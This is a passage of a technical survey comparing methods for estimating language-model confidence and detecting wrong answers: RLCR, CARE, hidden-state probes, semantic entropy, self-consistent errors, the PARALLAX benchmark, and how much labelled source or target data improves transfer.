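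How well RLCR's ranking of answers holds up on new datasets depends partly on how correctness is graded. Damani and colleagues graded HotpotQA by exact match but used a language-model judge for four of the six new datasets. In *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning*, Rodriguez and Rohrbach (2026) graded the released models on HotpotQA with the judge as well. RLCR's accuracy there rose from 62.1% to 86.1%, and its AUROC from 0.69 to 0.79. With these labels, AUROC falls from HotpotQA to the new datasets by 0.11 for RLCR and 0.14 for the classifier. RLCR's AUROC on the new datasets is still 0.09 higher than the classifier's, but it was already 0.07 higher on HotpotQA.

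The linear probe was also a weak baseline. Damani and colleagues probed only the last layer, and Stacey and colleagues had found that last-layer probes transfer worse than middle-layer ones. Damani and colleagues also had no baseline that measures agreement among sampled answers.

### Trained on mathematics

In a second experiment, Damani and colleagues trained on 15,000 mathematics problems with numerical answers. The in-distribution columns average three mathematics datasets, and the other columns average HotpotQA and the four non-mathematical datasets above.

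| Score | AUROC, mathematics | AUROC, five new datasets | ECE, mathematics | ECE, five new datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 0.78 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.33 |
| Linear probe | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.13 | 0.30 |
| Answer probability, training-free | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.43 |
| RLCR | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| RLCR after a warm-up | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.08 | 0.18 |

Here the classifier ranks answers much better than plain RLCR on mathematics and somewhat worse elsewhere. RLCR's AUROC also drops, by 0.07, so the near-constant AUROC in the HotpotQA experiment is not a general property of the method.

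The warm-up was ordinary fine-tuning on 500 solutions to which another model, DeepSeek-R1, had added analyses of possible mistakes. It gave the best ranking on new data but lowered accuracy there from 50.9% to 43.8%. The model often found the right answer in its reasoning and then wrote an unrelated number as its final answer. Warning against this in the prompt raised accuracy to 49.8% but lowered AUROC from 0.66 to 0.62, probably because these errors are easy to spot and had accounted for some of the good ranking.

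*RL-ARC* (Lee and Lee, 2026) repeated the comparison with its own training runs on mathematics and somewhat different test data. On Qwen2.5-7B, RLCR's AUROC fell from 0.58 on mathematics to 0.54 on new datasets, while a separately trained estimator fell from 0.72 to 0.51. On Qwen3-8B, RLCR fell from 0.76 to 0.66, the separate estimator from 0.83 to 0.57, and the answer probability from 0.76 to 0.50. The methods rank in the same order on new data as in the earlier comparison, but on Qwen2.5-7B even RLCR is close to guessing. Lee and Lee sampled eight answers per training question, whereas Damani and colleagues sampled 32, and the smaller number may have weakened RLCR.

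The paper's own method has the model state a second confidence within its reasoning. Training penalises a high value when the answer is wrong, and a mismatch between the two values when the answer is right. On Qwen2.5-7B, this gave an ECE of 0.16 on new datasets, compared with 0.20 for RLCR, but did not improve AUROC. Randomly reassigning the confidence values among the answers raised ECE only to 0.19. The model trained on correctness alone had an ECE of 0.50, so about nine tenths of the improvement over that model remained after the shuffling. Most of the improvement therefore came from stating lower and more varied confidence in general, and very little from giving higher confidence to the answers that were more likely to be correct.

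### A reward based on many answers at once

People who filter answers by confidence often start with an error rate they can tolerate. *Coverage at 5% error* is the largest share of answers they can keep, taking the most confident first, with at most 5% of the kept answers wrong. Kamath and colleagues used the same measure with a 20% limit. Unlike AUROC, coverage at a low error rate depends mainly on mistakes among the most confident answers.

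Ties also reduce coverage, because a threshold has to accept or reject all answers with the same confidence together. Suppose 60 of 100 answers have a model's highest confidence, 0.9, and six of those 60 are wrong. Accepting only those 60 gives an error rate of 10%, and accepting all 100 gives at least 6%, so coverage at 5% error is zero. Rodriguez and Rohrbach found that models trained with RLCR and similar rewards mostly output a few round confidence values, such as 0.8 and 0.9.

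Their method, CARE, rewards each confidence according to a threshold computed from a pool of answers to different questions. Suppose a pool contains five answers with confidences of 0.95, 0.90, 0.80, 0.70 and 0.60, and the third and fifth are wrong. With a 5% limit on errors, only the top two are acceptable, so the threshold τ is 0.90. With a 25% limit, the top four are acceptable and τ is 0.70. An answer with confidence c then earns

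+(c − τ)² if it is right and above the threshold, or wrong and below it

−(c − τ)² if it is right and below the threshold, or wrong and above it

The wrong answer at 0.80 receives a reward of 0.01 under the strict limit and a penalty of 0.01 under the loose one. The right answer at 0.70 receives a penalty of 0.04 under the strict limit, so training raises its confidence. CARE combines seven limits between 0 and 25%, and its pools contain 384 or 512 answers. CARE also keeps the reward for correctness and a small squared penalty like RLCR's, and adds rewards for varied confidence values.

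| Training data | Method | AUROC, in distribution | AUROC, new datasets | Coverage at 5% error, in distribution | Coverage at 5% error, new datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Classifier | 0.782 | 0.546 | 33.6% | 1.5% |
| Mathematics | RLCR | 0.678 | 0.615 | 0.8% | 4.9% |
| Mathematics | CARE | 0.837 | 0.673 | 42.4% | 15.9% |
| HotpotQA | Classifier | 0.721 | 0.583 | 14.2% | 6.0% |
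| HotpotQA | RLCR | 0.788 | 0.677 | 34.7% | 12.3% |
| HotpotQA | CARE | 0.807 | 0.714 | 74.7% | 23.6% |

CARE has the best ranking and the highest coverage in every setting. But it also does much worse on new data, and after training on mathematics its AUROC falls by 0.164, more than RLCR's. After training on HotpotQA, the model answers 58% of the questions in the new datasets correctly, so a perfect ranking would allow coverage of about 61% at 5% error. CARE does less well on a smaller model, Gemma 4 E2B, where its coverage at 5% error on new data after training on HotpotQA is 5.0%, compared with 7.8% for RLCR.

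The coverage figures are also more favourable than a user would get, because Rodriguez and Rohrbach find the best threshold for each test dataset using its own labels. A user with labels only from the source data would have to reuse a threshold chosen on that data, and the error rate could then exceed 5%. CARE's confidence values are not meant to be probabilities. After rescaling with labelled HotpotQA examples, CARE and RLCR both had an ECE of 0.274 on the new datasets.

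He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, avoid the separate threshold by having the user write a target accuracy into the prompt. The model then either answers or abstains. They trained on mathematics and HotpotQA together and tested on eight benchmarks, including science and obscure facts. When they raised the target from 10% to 90%, a model with 4 billion parameters abstained on about 49% of questions, up from about 19%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. That is still, on average, nine points below the 90% target.

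### Three explanations for the better transfer

Damani and colleagues offer three reasons why RLCR might transfer better than a classifier. Writing an analysis may help the model judge its answer. The labels change during training as the model gets better at answering, which may prevent it from relying on brittle cues. And because the same model produces the answer and the confidence, its confidence can use the representations that produce the answer.

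They tested the first reason directly. When they told the RLCR model to skip the analysis, its ECE on the six new datasets rose from 0.21 to 0.26. When they asked the model trained on correctness alone to write an analysis, its ECE fell from 0.46 to 0.39. Analysis helps, but the reward accounts for most of the difference between the two models. The RLCR model had learned to write an analysis before every confidence value, so some of the increase in its ECE may come from the change of format. The test did not measure AUROC, so it does not show whether analysis improves ranking.

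Nobody has isolated the effect of changing labels. The closest experiment started from the model already trained on correctness and applied the confidence reward only to the analysis and the confidence value. Answer accuracy stayed about the same during training, so the labels changed little. AUROC on new datasets was 0.57, far below RLCR's 0.68 and close to the classifier's 0.58.

That fits the second explanation, but the starting point may also be a cause. The model trained on correctness alone nearly always states a confidence close to 100%, and *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that reinforcement learning learns only from the confidence values the model samples. Damani and colleagues also suggest that learning to answer and learning to state confidence reinforce each other. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026)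 argues instead that the two objectives pull the weights in conflicting directions.

There is some evidence that labels go out of date as a model learns. In Rodriguez and Rohrbach's mathematics experiment, filling the pool with 5,000 or 10,000 answers, many of them from earlier versions of the model, reduced coverage at 5% error from 42.4% to zero. *Test-Time Confidence Adaptation under RL-Induced Trajectory Shift* (2026) fitted estimators to a base model's attempts at a task, applied them after reinforcement learning, and attributed their poor results mainly to the change in the model. Training an estimator alongside the model avoids this problem. But this advantage cannot explain RLCR's lead over the classifier, because Damani and colleagues had trained the classifier on the finished model's own answers.

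The same experiment with the confidence reward alone is evidence that shared representations are not a sufficient explanation, because there too a single model produced both the answer and the confidence. The linear probe also used the answering model's representations and did worse than the separate classifier, though this may be because its input came from the last layer. Researchers could distinguish between the second and third explanations by training a separate classifier alongside RLCR, on the same changing stream of answers and labels. If that classifier transferred as well as RLCR, a shared model would not be necessary for such transfer.

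Stated confidence can also transfer without reinforcement learning. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (Xi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained a linear probe on 10,000 TriviaQA questions and used it to score answers written by the reasoning model Qwen3-14B. It replaced the confidence stated in each answer with the probe's score, then fine-tuned the base version of the model on the edited answers. On three other sets of factual questions, average ECE fell from 0.542 to 0.113. The probe's scores were fixed before fine-tuning, so this much transfer does not require labels that change during training. However, all four datasets ask for short facts. On competition mathematics, the probe's ranking of answers transferred but its probabilities did not, as in the HotpotQA experiment with RLCR.

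Training on outcomes can also teach models to rely on shallow cues. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) trained multi-step agents to state how likely they were to complete a task. A predictor using only the step count so far and the output length matched or beat the trained confidence in two of three environments. A long attempt is a sign of likely failure, but the number of steps that counts as long differs from task to task.

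### Where the labels go

All of these methods are still supervised. In one pass over 20,000 HotpotQA questions, with 32 sampled answers to each, RLCR used 640,000 correctness labels, all computed from the 20,000 reference answers. Unlike a probe, these methods use the labels as rewards to train the weights that also produce the answers. They therefore need access to those weights and can change the model's accuracy, as the warm-up did.

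The answering model also learns errors in the labels. RLCR's ECE of 0.03 on HotpotQA means its average confidence was within three points of its 62% accuracy under exact match. The language-model judge marked 86% of the same model's answers correct. By the judge's standard, the model is underconfident by more than 20 points on the dataset it was trained on, because it learned how often its wording would match the reference.

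## Where training-free scores fail

A training-free score has no fitted weights that could fail on new data, but how well it works still depends on the task and the model. In ProbeDrift, for example, MSP was the best training-free score on short answers but no better than chance on long ones. Some failures come from the errors a model makes, some from its training, and some from the questions.

### Errors the model repeats in every sample

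In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how often models repeat the same wrong answer, an error that scores based on agreement cannot flag. For each wrong answer, they sampled 15 more answers at a temperature of 0.5 and called the error *self-consistent* if an entailment model judged that all 15 meant the same as the original. They tested nine instruction-tuned Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters on SciQ and TriviaQA. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many self-consistent errors or slightly more, so self-consistent errors made up a larger share of their errors.

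Tan and colleagues then tested detectors on two kinds of dataset with equal numbers of wrong answers. In one, all the wrong answers were self-consistent, and in the other, they all varied. These are AUROCs averaged over four models and both sources of questions:

| Method | Errors that vary | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Average log-probability of the tokens | 0.75 | 0.56 |
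| P(True) | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Probe trained on the other dataset | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Probe trained on the same dataset | 0.91 | 0.81 |

Semantic entropy was bound to do badly on self-consistent errors, since no correct answer can have lower entropy than they do. These errors also have high probabilities, which makes them hard to detect from log-probability. Training on correctness labels helps detect them even after a change of dataset, although the two datasets, SciQ and TriviaQA, both ask for short facts. Each probe was also trained on the same kind of error it was tested on, an advantage that a developer would not have.

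A second model can help too. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. Tan and colleagues therefore had another model read each answer, trained a probe on that model's hidden states, and averaged its score with that of the probe on the original model. When the probes were trained on one dataset and tested on the other, this raised the average AUROC on self-consistent errors from 0.75 to 0.83.

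Qwen3 4B's low-entropy errors on TriviaQA, which an accuracy probe could often detect, are another example of the problem. Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues also combined the accuracy probe with sampled semantic entropy in a logistic regression:

| Model, on TriviaQA | Semantic entropy | Accuracy probe | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 0.844 | 0.888 | 0.910 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.752 | 0.752 | 0.785 |
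| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.884 | 0.813 | 0.863 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.823 | 0.750 | 0.796 |

The combination helped two models and hurt the other two. Across all three datasets, it beat semantic entropy alone in only five of twelve cases. One likely reason is that the regression learned its weights from the same questions used to train the probe. The probe's scores are more accurate on those questions than on new ones, so the regression probably gave them too much weight. Phillips and colleagues acknowledge this bias but consider it mild.

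They also chose thresholds on separate questions to meet target error rates of 5% to 30%, and measured how far the actual error rates were from the targets. On TriviaQA, adding the probe reduced the average gap from 8.4 to 5.3 percentage points. Nearly all of that gain came from Gemma. For Qwen, the gap rose from 4.5 to 7.7 points even though the ranking had improved.

### Post-training and reasoning

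Many training-free scores rely on the probabilities the model learned in training. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) studied when those probabilities match accuracy in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*. They sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped them by meaning, and used the share of the most common answer as the model's confidence. They ran over 650 evaluations on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using two trivia and two mathematics datasets.

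Base models, which have only gone through pretraining, were well calibrated in nearly all cases when they answered directly. This was true of small models as well as large ones. Nakkiran and colleagues explain it by the pretraining loss, which is the negative log-probability of the training text. As an illustration, suppose a model gives its favourite answer a probability of 0.7 on questions where that answer is right 60% of the time. The part of the loss that depends on this probability is

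−0.6 log 0.7 − 0.4 log 0.3 = 0.696

Lowering the probability to 0.6 reduces the loss to 0.673. Pretraining tends to make such easy improvements, as long as the model can tell from the question how its answers will be distributed.

Rewarding a model for correct answers pushes it towards complete agreement among its samples, however uncertain the answer is. Suppose one answer is right 60% of the time and the only alternative 40% of the time. A model that always gives the first answer is right 60% of the time, compared with 52% (0.6² + 0.4²) for a model that gives the two answers in those proportions.

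Many of the instruction-tuned models in these experiments were miscalibrated, and most of those were overconfident. The cleanest comparison used three versions of Mistral 7B: the base model, one fine-tuned on example answers, and one that had also gone through direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Only the last was badly miscalibrated. That fits the explanation, because fine-tuning on examples uses the same loss as pretraining. But the comparison covers only one family of models, and preference optimisation differs from reinforcement learning on verified answers.

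Base models were calibrated on mathematics when they answered immediately, but underconfident when they reasoned first. On GSM8K, their most common answer after reasoning was almost always right, but many of their reasoning chains ended in other answers. Nakkiran and colleagues had predicted that reasoning would harm calibration because a model usually cannot predict its final answer before working through the problem. To test this, they trained LoRA adapters to predict the distribution of a model's final answers from the question alone. Calibration was worse where this distribution was harder to predict.

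Rodriguez and Rohrbach cite these experiments as evidence that post-training and reasoning make probability a worse predictor of correctness. The results don't establish this, because the experiments measured calibration, not ranking, and an overconfident model can still rank its answers well. According to the title of a paper by Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2025), which Nakkiran and colleagues themselves cite, chat models' probabilities are miscalibrated "but still predict correctness" on multiple-choice questions.

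There is still reason to expect some damage to ranking because, as Rodriguez and Rohrbach point out, the probability of a final answer depends heavily on the reasoning before it. Once a model has written "17 + 34 =", it will give 51 a probability close to 1, whether or not the problem called for adding those numbers. This may be why answer probability performed so unevenly on new datasets in RLCR's tests.

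Sharper probabilities can also make a model repeat the same wrong answer across samples when its answers would otherwise have varied. If a wrong answer has a probability of 0.7, ten samples will all give that answer only 3% of the time. If post-training raises its probability to 0.98, they will all give it 82% of the time. All the models in the study of self-consistent errors were instruction-tuned, so we can't tell from the study how many of their repeated errors came from the tuning.

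Training-free scores also have a kind of source data, the pretraining text. The explanation above predicts calibration only on questions that resemble that text. For example, Nakkiran and colleagues would not expect calibration on TruthfulQA's misconceptions.

### A benchmark where supervised probes win

*PARALLAX* compared 22 detection methods on six collections of labelled responses. Hussain and Kantarcioglu ran all 22 on Llama-3.3-70B and a few on eleven other models. In four of the collections, the prompt contains both a correct and a false answer. They describe the responses in the other two, HaluBench (questions from several fields) and RAGTruth (texts that should agree with supplied passages), as freely generated.

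Hussain and Kantarcioglu also built a control for wording. It compares the words in the false answer with those in the reference answer, giving more weight to rare words, and uses nothing from inside a model. Its AUROC was 0.98 on HaluEval, 0.89 on a legal collection, 0.71 on a medical one and 0.69 on TruthfulQA. They discount a method's result if its AUROC is within 0.05 of the control's.

A control score of 0.98 means that wording alone can recover the labels, so a similar score from a probe is no evidence that the probe detects what the model knows. The control score does not prove that the probe used the wording, since the control has the reference answer to compare with. Rerunning the benchmark with answers written by the model gives more direct evidence. DRIFT, the paper's own supervised probe, which reads differences between layers, scored 0.96 on HaluEval's ready-made answers but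 only 0.62 on the model's own.

On HaluBench, DRIFT and SAPLMA both averaged 0.879 over the twelve models. The only training-free score tested on all twelve was SelfCheckGPT, which looks for contradictions among ten samples, and it averaged 0.557. For Llama-3.3-70B, the results include:

| Method | Uses correctness labels | AUROC, HaluBench | AUROC, RAGTruth |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRIFT | yes | 0.91 | 0.47 |
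| SAPLMA | yes | 0.91 | 0.46 |
| Probe on the variance of activations over ten samples | yes | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| Wording control | not a detector | 0.77 | not available |
| Contrast with deliberately corrupted answers | no | 0.68 | 0.57 |
| MIND (trained on entropy instead of correctness) | no | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| P(True) | no | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Average log-probability | no | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| SelfCheckGPT | no | 0.54 | 0.54 |

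The paper describes the label-free methods as near chance on HaluBench, which understates those that reached 0.67 or 0.68. It also states that every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57 on RAGTruth, but the probe on activation variance scored 0.78 and another supervised method scored 0.39. If the 0.78 is correct, methods that use internal signals can work on RAGTruth. Most of the other RAGTruth scores are too close to chance to rank, because the held-out part of the dataset has only 100 responses, which gives an AUROC near 0.5 a standard error of about 0.06.

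Supervised methods do lead on HaluBench, but their lead may partly reflect wording. The control scored higher there than any label-free method, and a probe trained on HaluBench's labels can learn wording cues that MSP and P(True) cannot. DRIFT's lead of 0.14 over the control is therefore a better guide to what it detects beyond wording than its lead of 0.35 over log-probability.

Training-free scores may also have been at a disadvantage because they were applied to answers the models hadn't written. The paper lists a single set of 500 HaluBench responses, half of them wrong, for all twelve models, which suggests that the models read existing responses instead of writing their own. Semantic entropy and similar scores measure a model's uncertainty about the answers it would give, which may have little to do with whether someone else's answer is right.

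### Familiar and unfamiliar questions

The best training-free score can also change with the dataset. *Measuring Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in LLMs* (Wang, Moktar et al., 2025) compared twelve uncertainty measures on answers from Llama-2-7b-chat. It treated CoQA and bAbIQA, whose questions are about a supplied text, as familiar and ALCUNA as unfamiliar. ALCUNA's questions are about invented entities built from the attributes of real ones, so the model cannot have seen those entities in training. "Unfamiliar" here means outside the model's knowledge, whereas out-of-distribution tests of probes use data that differs from the probe's training data.

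The table gives PRRs for six of the measures. Gemma 7B graded the answers for the first three columns, and students graded a sample of 600 ALCUNA answers for the last.

| Measure | CoQA | bAbIQA | ALCUNA | ALCUNA, human grades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean token entropy | 0.419 | 0.092 | −0.131 | 0.711 |
| Perplexity | 0.381 | 0.320 | −0.103 | 0.658 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.285 | 0.305 | 0.313 | 0.647 |
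| MSP | 0.280 | 0.418 | −0.368 | 0.512 |
| P(True) | 0.136 | 0.024 | −0.032 | 0.334 |
| Mahalanobis distance | −0.139 | 0.352 | 0.414 | 0.334 |

With Gemma as the grader, MSP is the best of the twelve measures on bAbIQA and the worst on ALCUNA, while Mahalanobis distance is the worst on CoQA and the best on ALCUNA. Wang and colleagues conclude that measures based on token probabilities suit familiar questions, and that distance-based measures and P(True) are more useful on unfamiliar ones.

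By their human grades, however, mean token entropy is the best measure on ALCUNA and perplexity the second best, while Mahalanobis distance is near the bottom. Some of the disagreement may come from "I don't know" replies, which the ALCUNA instructions allowed and which were meant to receive the top grade. ALCUNA's questions also come without a text to read, so familiarity is not the only difference between the datasets.

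The ranking changes a great deal even between the two familiar datasets, where mean token entropy falls from first to eleventh place. This result does not depend on how unfamiliar data is defined, but it comes from only one model, and the ALCUNA results make the grades behind it hard to trust.

### Consistency and correctness

Chen, Da and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, that these failures have a common cause. In their view, most uncertainty methods for language models are a form of unsupervised clustering, which measures how consistent a model is with itself, not whether it is right. Their conference slides give the hypothetical example of a model that answers "Sydney" three times when asked for the capital of Australia. Its consistency score would be high, which would suggest trusting the answer even though it is wrong.

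The argument is clearest for semantic entropy, which explicitly sorts answers into groups. Other methods link sampled answers in a graph, with stronger links between more similar answers, and estimate how many groups the graph contains. Chen and colleagues extend the argument to P(True) by claiming that it divides the model's hidden states into regions of high and low confidence. They exempt perplexity and token entropy, ensembles of separately trained models, and supervised classifiers such as Azaria and Mitchell's. They want more methods like the supervised classifiers, because correctness labels tie the score to something outside the model.

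They also found that the methods largely disagree about which questions are most uncertain. On a set of science questions, they compared the 10% that semantic entropy rated most uncertain with the 10% that P(True) did. Only 8% of the questions in either group were in both, compared with about 5% for two random selections.

Chen and colleagues consider the objection that uncertainty is supposed to describe what a model believes. On this view, if the model has learned to firmly believe something false, a good score should indicate high confidence, and the fault lies with the model. They reply that such a score is useless as a safeguard, and that researchers already evaluate these scores against correctness whenever they report AUROC. The reply is convincing for anyone who wants to filter answers, but it does not show that the scores fail to measure belief.

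Another objection is that consistency is a good enough proxy for correctness, since it achieves high AUROCs on standard benchmarks. Chen and colleagues answer that easy cases dominate these averages and that consistency fails on confident errors, where users most need a warning. The experiments on self-consistent errors support both sides. Semantic entropy was useless on errors that repeat, but its AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.92 on errors that vary. Its overall value therefore depends on the mix. If a share s of a model's errors is self-consistent, these averages imply an AUROC of roughly

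0.88 × (1 − s) + 0.46 × s

This is 0.84 if a tenth of the errors repeat and 0.67 if half do. The calibration of base models is further evidence that consistency can be informative. When 70% of a base model's direct answers agreed on an answer, that answer was right about 70% of the time, without any fitting to correctness labels.

The claim about P(True) is the weakest part of the argument. Chen and colleagues support it with a plot in which answers with high and low P(True) occupy different regions of the hidden states. But any score computed from hidden states, including an accuracy probe, could produce such a plot. If P(True) measured only consistency, it should also have failed on self-consistent errors, but it averaged 0.66 on them.

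### What a stable baseline is worth

A training-free score doesn't depend on a probe's training data, but it may perform poorly, so a probe can lose much of its accuracy under shift and still do better. On HaluBench, the average log-probability scored 0.56. Hussain and Kantarcioglu trained DRIFT on each of the other five collections and tested it on HaluBench. It scored 0.73 after training on HaluEval and 0.59 after training on TruthfulQA, both better than log-probability. After training on the legal, medical and RAGTruth data, it scored between 0.31 and 0.35, which means it ranked the responses backwards.

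When a probe beats a training-free score on new data, the probe may have transferred well, or the score may perform poorly on that data. To distinguish these cases, a comparison needs several training-free scores and a probe trained on the target data. The best training-free score on one dataset can be among the worst on another, so users need labelled answers from the target data to check their choice of score, just as they do to check a transferred probe.

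## How much labelled data closes the gap

A developer can label more answers from the datasets already in use, answers from additional source datasets, or answers from the target data. The same number of labels helps much more in some of these cases than in others, and a theorem about learning from one dataset and predicting on another partly explains why.

### The part of the error that source labels reduce

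Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A Theory of Learning from Different Domains*, proved an upper limit on the error a classifier makes on target data. Let h be a classifier from some class, such as all linear probes on one layer. Leaving out a term for estimating d from samples, the limit is

target error of h ≤ source error of h + ½ d(source, target) + λ

Error here means the share of answers that the classifier misjudges. The *divergence* d measures how differently the class of classifiers behaves on the source and target data. Any two classifiers in the class disagree on some share of the source data and some share of the target data, and d is twice the largest difference between those shares over all pairs. It depends only on the inputs, so a developer can estimate it from unlabelled target answers.

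The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of source error and target error that a single classifier can achieve. It is large when the same features are associated with right answers in the source and wrong answers in the target, as under concept shift. Estimating λ requires target labels.

More source labels help training to find a classifier with a low source error. They leave d and λ unchanged, because these depend on the two datasets and the class of classifiers, not on which classifier training picks. In an invented example, a probe misjudges 18% of source answers after training on 200 labels and 10% after training on an unlimited number:

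| Target data | Source labels | Source error | ½ d | λ | Limit on target error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar | 200 | 0.18 | 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.46 |
| Similar | unlimited | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.38 |
| Dissimilar | 200 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.73 |
| Dissimilar | unlimited | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.65 |

The extra labels lower the limit by 0.08 in both cases. For the dissimilar target, the limit stays above 0.5, the error rate of a coin toss, even with unlimited labels.

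The theorem gives only an upper limit, so the actual target error may be much lower. For probes on hidden states, this limit is often too high to be useful. With thousands of dimensions, some linear probe can usually put all source states on one side and all target states on the other. A second probe that labels every answer as correct then agrees with the first on all of one dataset and disagrees on all of the other, so ½ d reaches its maximum value of 1. The theorem is still useful for working out which kind of data reduces which part of the error.

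Some evidence suggests that transfer is worse between datasets whose hidden states are further apart. In *Toward Better Generalisation in Uncertainty Estimators*, Ha and Vo (2025) trained random forests on hidden states from the middle of Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B, using six datasets that test factual recall, reading comprehension or common sense. In a two-dimensional plot of the hidden states, the recall and reading datasets lay closer to each other than to the common-sense ones. For Llama2-7B, AUROC was 0.72 to 0.80 in distribution, 0.66 to 0.73 for transfer between recall and reading, and 0.52 to 0.57 for transfer when either the source or the target tested common sense.

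Azizian and colleagues' results also point to the divergence. A single probe could work on all seven of their datasets, so λ is about as small as it could be, yet probes trained on six of them failed on the seventh. By the theorem, the target error can be large while the source error and λ are small only if the divergence is large. More labels from the same six datasets would not have reduced the divergence.

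### More labels from the same sources

Probes need few labels in distribution. Srey and colleagues trained linear probes for Qwen-3-8B on increasing numbers of labelled answers. Average AUROC reached a useful level at around 128 to 256 labels, and further labels improved it only modestly. Probes on the last hidden state did well with few examples, even though that state has thousands of dimensions. One likely reason is that a probe doesn't have to estimate every weight accurately. The difference between the average hidden states for right and wrong answers gives a workable direction, and a few hundred examples are enough to estimate it roughly.

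That saving does not carry over to other data. The hidden-state probe trained on 256 biography claims performed worse than token entropy, which needs no labels, on long texts about other subjects. It still did better on those texts than the probe trained on 27 times as many short benchmark answers, although the labels for the two training sets came from different judges.

Kapoor and colleagues fine-tuned models on 200 to 20,000 labels to predict correctness, and tested them on open-ended MMLU. With about 1,000 labels, the estimators beat both the zero-shot classifier and the grouping of ten sampled answers. Ranking and calibration kept improving with more labels, but each additional label helped less after about 5,000, and 1,000 labels were almost as good as 20,000.

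Two details limit how far the figure of 1,000 labels generalizes. The labels came from 16 benchmarks, so the sample was small but varied. The two baselines were also weak on this test, which made them fairly easy to beat. If MSP already works well on a developer's short-answer task, improving on it may take more labels, or labels may not help at all.

Stacey and colleagues measured the effect of more source labels at a fixed distance from the target. They repeated part of ProbeDrift with two and four times the usual 1,800 labels. The table gives PRR for SAPLMA on Llama-3.1-8B, averaged over SciQ, TriviaQA and PubMedQA:

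| Layer and number of labels | In distribution | Leave-one-out | Several datasets, different task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle layer, 1,800 | 0.59 | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| Middle layer, 3,600 | 0.59 | 0.37 | 0.17 |
| Middle layer, 7,200 | 0.62 | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| Last layer, 1,800 | 0.51 | 0.17 | −0.10 |
| Last layer, 3,600 | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| Last layer, 7,200 | 0.56 | 0.22 | 0.09 |

When the labels increase from 1,800 to 7,200, the middle-layer probe gains 0.03 in distribution, 0.04 in the leave-one-out test and 0.02 after training on another task. The last-layer probe gains more, but with 7,200 labels it still performs much worse than the middle-layer probe with 1,800. Using the middle layer instead of the last helps more here than quadrupling the labels, and it requires no extra labelled data.

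The size of these gains is uncertain because scores vary between training runs. Over five runs with 1,800 labels, the middle-layer probe averaged 0.31 in the leave-one-out test and 0.22 after training on another task, so the single run in the table scored above average. The 0.17 with 3,600 labels is about one standard deviation below the 0.22 average, so the drop is probably noise. Measured from the five-run averages, the gains from 7,200 labels are 0.09 and 0.10. Even by this more favourable measure, quadrupling the labels closed about a third of the gap to the in-distribution score in the leave-one-out test and a little over a quarter after training on another task.

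Obeso and colleagues' trivia-trained probes met the same limit on long texts, where more trivia answers did not help.

### Labels from additional datasets

Spreading the same number of labels over more datasets can help where adding labels does not. Kamath and colleagues found this with their calibrator, and Liu, Chen and colleagues found it with probes trained on 41 datasets. A varied source is likely to cover more of the ways the target can differ, which lowers the divergence in the theorem.

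Adding one dataset is usually not enough to have this effect. Ha and Vo trained some of their random forests on two datasets and tested them on a third with the same answer format. In twelve such tests using hidden states alone, training on both sources changed AUROC by between −0.04 and +0.02 compared with training on the better source alone, and raised it in only seven. Compared with training on the worse source alone, it raised AUROC in all twelve, by up to 0.16. On SQuAD with Llama2-7B, for example, the forest's AUROC was 0.571 after training on the common-sense dataset Winogrande, 0.733 after TriviaQA and 0.735 after both. A developer without target labels can't tell which source is better, so training on both reduces the risk of relying on the worse one.

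### A few hundred labels from the target

*Generalized Correctness Models* tested a change of answering model separately from a change of dataset. It fine-tuned Qwen3-8B with LoRA on graded answers from eight models, using about 10,000 MMLU answers from each. The training prompts contained the question, the answering model's name and its answer. The estimator's confidence was the probability it gave to "yes" when asked whether the answer was correct. For comparison, the paper also trained dedicated estimators, each on about 10,000 labelled answers from only the model and dataset being tested.

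| Test | AUROC, general estimator | AUROC, dedicated estimator | ECE, general estimator | ECE, dedicated estimator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New model (Phi-3-mini), MMLU | 0.876 | 0.853 | 0.017 | 0.026 |
| New model (Qwen3-32B), MMLU | 0.877 | 0.876 | 0.029 | 0.022 |
| New dataset, TriviaQA | 0.896 | 0.895 | 0.105 | 0.023 |
| TriviaQA, after adjustment on 5% of the dataset | 0.896 | 0.895 | 0.031 | 0.023 |

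The general estimator was trained without labels from either of the new models, yet it ranked their answers at least as well as the dedicated estimators did. This may be partly because it was trained on eight times as many labels. Another experiment in the paper suggests a further reason. After training on Llama3-70B's graded answers, Qwen2.5-72B predicted whether Llama3-70B's answers were correct with an AUROC of 0.875, compared with 0.788 for Llama3-70B itself. With only the questions as input, the two models performed about equally, at 0.753 and 0.747. The stronger model's advantage therefore came from its greater knowledge of the subject, which applies to any model's answers. A developer who changes models may therefore be able to keep using the old labels.

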